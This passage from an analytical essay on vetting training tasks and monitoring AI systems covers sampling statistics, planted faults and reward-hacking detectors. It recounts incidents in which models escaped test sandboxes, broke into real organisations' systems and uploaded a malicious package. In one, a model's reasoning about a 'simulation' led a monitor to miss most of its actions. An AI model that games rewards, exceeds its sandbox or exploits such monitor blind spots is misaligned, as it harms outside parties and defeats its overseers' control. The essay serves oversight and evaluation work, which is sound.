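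The unflagged tasks may include other lenient tests. The filter relied partly on failed attempts, and a lenient test may not produce any because it lets wrong work pass. For *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, Jonathan Gabor audited 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.

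OpenAI could have answered much of this with a small random sample. If the engineers had also reviewed 100 random tasks from the 445 unflagged ones and found no fault, OpenAI could have ruled out 12 or more broken tasks among the 445 at 95% confidence, because the chance of drawing 100 sound tasks when 12 are broken is 4.5%. The filter's sensitivity would then have been at least 96% by the engineers' count. If the sample had contained five broken tasks, the best estimate would have been 22 misses and a sensitivity of 92%.

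Reviewing this sample takes 300 hours at three hours per task, or 1,500 if five engineers each review every task. The extra engineers are worth having because, if reviewers recognise only half of the broken tasks, finding none in the sample rules out only a total of about 25 or more, instead of 12 or more.

### What a strong guarantee costs

SWE-bench Pro is small and has many faults, which makes it cheap to check. It costs far more to show that a large collection has almost no bad tasks. In the running example, the screen leaves about 47,500 tasks unflagged. To rule out *K* or more bad tasks among *U* unflagged ones at 95% confidence, reviewers who catch a share *r* of the bad tasks they read need about

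*U*(1 − 0.05^(1/*K*)) / *r*

clean reviews. The hours in the table assume perfect reviewers who take three hours per task.

| Bad tasks ruled out | Clean reviews, perfect reviewers | Expert hours | Clean reviews if reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 45,100 | 135,000 | Impossible |
| 10 or more | 12,300 | 37,000 | 24,600 |
| 100 or more | 1,400 | 4,200 | 2,800 |
| 200 or more | 710 | 2,100 | 1,400 |
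| 500 or more | 280 | 850 | 570 |

To rule out ten or more bad tasks, experts have to review 12,300 tasks and find no bad ones. At $100 an hour, this costs about $3.7 million, a quarter of the price of vetting the entire collection. If they find one bad task, they can rule out only 17 or more, counting the one they found.

The screen does not reduce the number of expert reviews this guarantee requires, because the guarantee has to hold even if the screen is worthless. Without the screen, experts would need about 12,900 clean reviews drawn from all 50,000 tasks. With it, they need 12,300 from the unflagged tasks and also have to read the 2,508 flagged ones, for a total of about 14,800.

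Ruling out the presence of 200 bad tasks, the number in Guo and colleagues' attacks, is affordable. If reviewers recognise every poisoned task they read, it takes 710 reviews that find no bad task and costs about $210,000.

### Planted test cases

To measure sensitivity directly, a developer needs about 100 known bad tasks. If 10% of tasks are bad, reviewers would find that many after reviewing about 1,000 tasks at random. If only 10 in 50,000 are bad, they would need to review 500,000 tasks, ten times the whole collection. Making the bad tasks is far cheaper. The developer takes tasks that have passed a full vetting, puts a fault in each, runs the screen on them and counts how many it flags.

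If the screen flags 90% of the planted tasks, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity depends on how many there were:

| Planted tasks | Flagged | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68–99% |
| 50 | 45 | 78–97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82–95% |
| 400 | 360 | 87–93% |

A hundred planted tasks are enough for most decisions. With ten independent bad tasks and 1,000 reviews of flagged tasks, raising the screen's sensitivity from 82% to 95% increases the detection probability only from 95% to 97%. Planting 300 more tasks to narrow the interval for sensitivity would therefore hardly change the plan.

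These intervals treat the planted tasks as independent. If someone makes ten versions of each of ten faults, and the screen either flags every version of a fault or misses them all, then flagging 90 of the 100 tasks is equivalent to flagging nine of ten, and the interval is 55% to almost 100%. Ten different faults with one version each would be just as informative, so it is more useful to add new faults than new versions of the same ones.

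The developer can also use planted tasks to test the experts. If it mixes 50 of them into the reviewers' ordinary work without saying which they are, the share that the reviewers catch estimates *r*. At three hours each, reviewing them takes 150 hours. The planted tasks might also keep reviewers more alert, since they would see bad tasks more often. The developer has to keep a list of the planted tasks and remove them all before training, or they will harm the model.

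The result applies only to faults like the planted ones. Whoever plants a fault has already thought of it, and has probably described it in the screen's prompt too. Mohl and colleagues planted faults while developing their scanners but used only naturally occurring faults in the final measurements. One scanner then misread a benchmark built around conversations with a user, a format missing from the development set, and treated the ordinary exchange of messages as leaked information.

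*RH-Detect* (2026) reports a similar problem on a larger scale. Running the same reward-hacking detector on data from different sources changed the measured performance as much as switching detectors did. A detector that scores 90% on one team's planted hacks could therefore score much lower on hacks that a model invents during training.

The developer can partly remedy this by having people who have never seen the screen's prompt plant some of the faults, and by reporting the catch rate for those faults separately. In Kezendirane's experiment, Gemini missed every case of a trick that the prompt did not list, which a test set limited to the listed tricks would not have revealed. People can plant only the faults they can imagine, so the developer still needs random reviews of unflagged tasks to look for other kinds.

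## How cascades fail in use, and how the failure shows

Planted faults and random samples show how a cascade performs on the items it receives, but in daily use some items may never reach the screen. The signal used to pick out suspects may miss one kind of fault, bad items may look ordinary, and experts may fall behind or copy the screen's verdict. In each case the cascade keeps running and reports few problems, so the developer has to look elsewhere for signs of failure.

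### Items that never reach the screen

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, it had found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in.

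Anthropic's search for incidents missed a fourth one, from January. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. One transcript recorded an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into other organisations' systems. Even a perfect screen would have missed this incident, because nobody had given it the transcript.

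Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, as well as transcripts from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement learning environments and sub-agents. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

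The cheap first stage made a search of this size practical. At the earlier price of 50 cents per 100,000-token transcript, having a model read 9.2 million transcripts costs $4.6 million, while reading all 481 million would cost about $240 million.

The search found all four known incidents, but this shows only that it catches at least about 47% of incidents, at 95% confidence. A search that catches 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). Even the 47% figure is generous, because all four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner and probably resemble one another. Anthropic also knew about all four before it began the wider search. If it designed the filter with them in mind, finding them again shows only that the filter catches the incidents it was designed to catch.

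The lack of new incidents is more informative. If the search catches 47% of incidents and there were five others, it would miss all five only 4% of the time. If it catches only 20%, there would have to be 14 others for missing them all to be that unlikely. But this reasoning applies only to incidents that leave the signs the filter looks for. If a connection ran through an internal relay, for example, the transcript might contain neither a public IP address nor a web address.

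Even if 10,000 transcripts sampled at random from the other 472 million were all clean, up to 0.03% of the 472 million, or about 140,000 transcripts, could still be affected. For events this rare, it is more useful to make sure that the search covers every place where transcripts are stored.

The clearest sign that the screen is missing items is a mismatch between the number of transcripts it has read and the usage recorded elsewhere. A developer can compare that number with the sandboxes the training system created for rollouts and the tokens the billing system recorded. The totals needn't agree exactly, since the system may copy a sandbox for grading. But if an environment has used 5,000 sandboxes and the screen has read none of its transcripts, something is wrong. The developer can also put a marked test record in every log store and check that each one reaches the screen. Another sign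 is a bad item that someone finds by accident, as in the January incident.

Missing items lower the sensitivity of the whole cascade. If a screen reads 90% of tasks and flags 85% of the bad ones it reads, it flags only 76.5% of all bad tasks. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists coverage first among six claims for independent evaluators to test from inside AI companies. A developer that finds missing items should screen them, then check whether other records from the same source are missing too.

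### Faults that the selecting signal can't show

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. This selection made sense for OpenAI's goal of learning why models still failed, but an audit of failed tasks will rarely include tasks whose tests accept wrong work, because a model can easily pass them.

The faults it found fit this pattern. Besides the tests that were too strict about implementation details, 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features the instruction didn't mention, and 5.1% had miscellaneous problems. Both kinds of faulty test reject good work, and no category covered tests that accept bad work.

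The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of them. Rajan's newer model wrote wrong patches that passed the tests for 57.8% of 49 tasks from the same benchmark. If that rate held for the 362 unaudited tasks, about 210 of them would accept wrong patches.

Once a model has seen the answers, its failures can also stop revealing tests that are too strict. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction doesn't explicitly request. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release history. The test is still unfair, but a reviewer who looks for faulty tests among this model's failures won't find it. Training could have the same effect if a model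 sees a task several times and learns its unstated details, because its pass rate then rises and the task no longer looks suspicious.

Other signals have blind spots too:

| How the developer picks items | Faults that stay hidden | Another way to pick items |
|---|---|---|
| Models often fail the task | Tests that accept wrong work, answers the model remembers | Submit wrong solutions and read passing rollouts |
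| The reference solution fails | Poisoned instructions with sound tests | Compare instructions across tasks |
| The transcript contains a web address | Cheating inside the sandbox | Check commands and file changes |
| The model's reasoning mentions cheating | Cheating the model doesn't mention | Judge the actions without the reasoning |

If every confirmed fault causes good work to be rejected, or every one involves the network, the signal may be finding only one kind of fault. The list of confirmed faults should therefore show the type of each fault as well as the total. Recording how each fault was found also helps. If users or later training runs keep revealing a kind of fault that the cascade never flags, the developer needs another signal for it.

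Reviewing a random sample of the tasks that the signal didn't pick would help find faults it missed. If OpenAI had reviewed 60 of the remaining 362, the sample would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given fault present in 5% of them. With six reviewers each spending 20 to 40 minutes per task, this would have taken 120 to 240 reviewer hours. The reviewers would also have had to look for tests that accept wrong work, since instructions written for failed tasks might not cover them.

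### Bad items that look ordinary

The training monitor caught about 90% of sample reward hacks in Anthropic's April 2026 test, but it was weaker against hacks that a model had repeatedly disguised.

Anthropic considers the repeated disguises unrealistic because it does not train against this monitor. Training against a monitor means lowering the reward whenever the monitor flags something. A model could then raise its reward either by behaving well or by learning to evade the monitor, and the developer would have trouble telling which. Without that penalty, the model has much less reason to hide anything from the monitor.

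This is a good argument for hacks that arise by accident, but the monitors still influence training indirectly, because Anthropic acts on what they find. To limit this, Anthropic keeps three sets of cases separate. It uses the monitors as a final test, recreates each problem they find in a small fixed evaluation, and takes the data for fixing the problem from a third source. A developer can do the same with a screen by using different cases to build, adjust and measure it.

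A technical error also gave the program that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. That program wasn't the monitor, but rewards that depend on a model's reasoning could change how the model words it. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected the model.

Anthropic's argument also doesn't cover people who supply tasks. If a supplier can edit and resubmit a rejected task until it passes, the process selects for tasks that the screen accepts, even when the supplier is honest. The developer can check resubmitted tasks with a different screen or send a share of them to an expert. If experts find more faults in tasks that passed on the third attempt than in those that passed on the first, suppliers are probably fixing only the faults the screen detects.

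A model's mistaken account of what it is doing can also mislead a monitor. In one of the summer's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, while its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later ran its offline monitor on the transcripts of the three incidents from its July report. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

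Always removing the reasoning would have caused a different failure. In the incident with an internal research model, the monitor raised a flag only because the model identified the harm in writing, not because of its commands or their results. The monitor did better on Claude Opus 4.7, flagging about half of its actions during the attack. A safer design is to judge each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and send it on if either version is flagged. This roughly doubles the cost of the screen and adds false alarms. It also shows when the model's explanations are affecting the verdicts, because the two versions will often disagree.

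Test results also depend on who or what makes the test cases. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A developer should therefore use cases from several sources and plan for the highest miss rate among those sources.

A screen's past test results may not apply to a new model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Developers should therefore retest the screen on rollouts from each new model. If the flag rate drops sharply after the model changes, the developer should find out why before taking it as good news.

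### Too many flags, and verdicts copied from the screen

A screen can flag so much that the developer stops using it. Anthropic's released products use classifiers to block cyberattacks. When the company ran them on transcripts of the three July incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each and would have blocked all three attacks. But Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests, because attacking a target is the assignment there and they would flag nearly everything, and because it wants to see what a model can do without safeguards.

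A narrower check works better in that setting. Anthropic's newer monitors check for unexpected internet access or attempts to leave the sandbox, and they reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A screen for training tasks could likewise check whether a rollout changed the test files, instead of whether anything about it looks suspicious.

More often, the experts fall behind. In the running example, the screen flags 2,508 tasks and the developer can pay for 1,000 reviews, which leaves 1,508 flags unread. If 2,508 new flags arrive every month, the backlog passes 9,000 within six months. Reviewers may then hurry. To review all 2,508 flags in the same 3,000 hours, they would have to cut each review from three hours to about 72 minutes.

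Shorter reviews can catch more bad tasks if they let experts read more of the flagged ones. Experts who read 40% of the flagged tasks and recognise 80% of the bad ones they read catch about 32% of the bad tasks flagged. Reading every flagged task more quickly is better if they still recognise more than 32%. If they recognise 50%, the chance of catching at least one of ten bad tasks rises from 96% to over 99%, but if they recognise only 20%, it falls to 84%. The danger is that experts hurry and nobody measures the effect, so the developer still assumes a recognition rate of 80%.

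Three numbers give early warning:

- the age of the oldest unread flag
- the median time per review
- the share of planted faults that experts catch

If the first rises or the other two fall, the queue is too long. A drop in the share of flags that experts confirm is harder to interpret, because the screen may have become worse or the experts less careful.

To prevent this, the developer can cap weekly reviews at the number the experts can do properly, and decide in advance what happens to the remaining flags. Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first is efficient, but low-scoring ones might then never be reviewed. A developer with 1,000 reviews could use 800 on the highest-scoring flags and 200 on a random sample of the other 1,708. If faults are common, the sample also tests the ranking, because the scores aren't helping if experts confirm faults as often in the sample as among the highest-scoring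 flags. With only ten bad tasks in the collection, there would be too few faults to compare.

Flagged tasks can stay out of the training run until somebody reviews them. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen flags in the example, the unread ones held back would make up 3% of the collection and include about five of the ten bad tasks. Releasing them to meet a deadline would put those bad tasks into training and lose much of the screen's benefit. This is one reason to report what happened to unread flags as well as how many there were.

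Experts can also defer to the screen, for example by glancing at its explanation and confirming whatever it flagged. Direct measurements of this among people who vet training tasks are hard to find, but Anthropic made a related mistake when investigating the incidents. In July, the company called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, partly because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed.

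In one of the tests behind that change, Anthropic gave new copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands from the incident, without the preceding transcript. These copies were much more likely than the original to see signs of a real system. Human reviewers can likewise look at the evidence before they read anyone's explanation of it.

For a flagged task, an expert reads the instruction, tests and reference solution and records a verdict before opening the screen's analysis. If the analysis changes the expert's mind, the expert records a second verdict. OpenAI's engineers followed a similar order when they reviewed SWE-bench Pro. The expert still benefits from the screen's evidence, and the developer can count how often it changed the verdict and in which direction.

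Experts can agree with the screen at a high rate without deferring to it. Suppose experts who see the screen's findings confirm 190 of 200 flags, while others who don't see them confirm 140 of a similar 200. The extra 50 may be copied verdicts or real faults that the screen's evidence helped experts notice. Reproducing each fault, for example by running a correct solution that the tests reject, would show which are real. The developer can also mix in sound tasks with made-up fault reports and count how many the experts confirm.

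A second review can miss experts' deference to the screen if it covers only some of their verdicts. In OpenAI's February audit, the second team rechecked only the problems that the first engineers had reported. That removes mistaken reports but doesn't find faults that all the first engineers missed. To find tasks that experts wrongly cleared because of a low screening score, someone also has to recheck a sample of the cleared tasks.

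### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic also raised the question of how much a good monitoring record proves. The review concerned the risk that Anthropic's models cause catastrophic harm, which is a much larger question than whether a training task is faulty. But part of the evidence came from the two-stage filter Anthropic uses to monitor its own use of its models.

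Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe misalignment that shows up everywhere is "very unlikely". It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic lists among its limitations that the models may be better at acting covertly, or may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

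In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

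Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR reports that there were no redactions and that its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review of the text. By September 9, before the review came out, Anthropic had signed a separate agreement for METR to investigate the summer's incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information.

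Anthropic and METR therefore agree more about the current level of risk than about the evidence for it. METR's doubts about the monitoring are persuasive because Anthropic's own test in September showed that the monitor described in the August report would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The disagreement will matter more as models improve, because the argument from limited capabilities will weaken and more of the assurance will have to come from monitoring.

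### What a review report should disclose

Readers need these figures to judge whether a cascade was adequate:

- the number of items that existed, counted independently of the screen, and the number the screen read
- the number of flags, how many of them experts read, and what happened to the others
- the number of unflagged items that experts read at random, and how many were bad
- the screen's catch rate for each kind of fault, with its 95% interval, the number of test cases and who made them
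- the median hours per review and the share of planted faults that experts caught
- the share of verdicts that experts recorded before seeing the screen's opinion, and how many they later changed
- the date of the last test, with the versions of the screen and of the model that produced the rollouts
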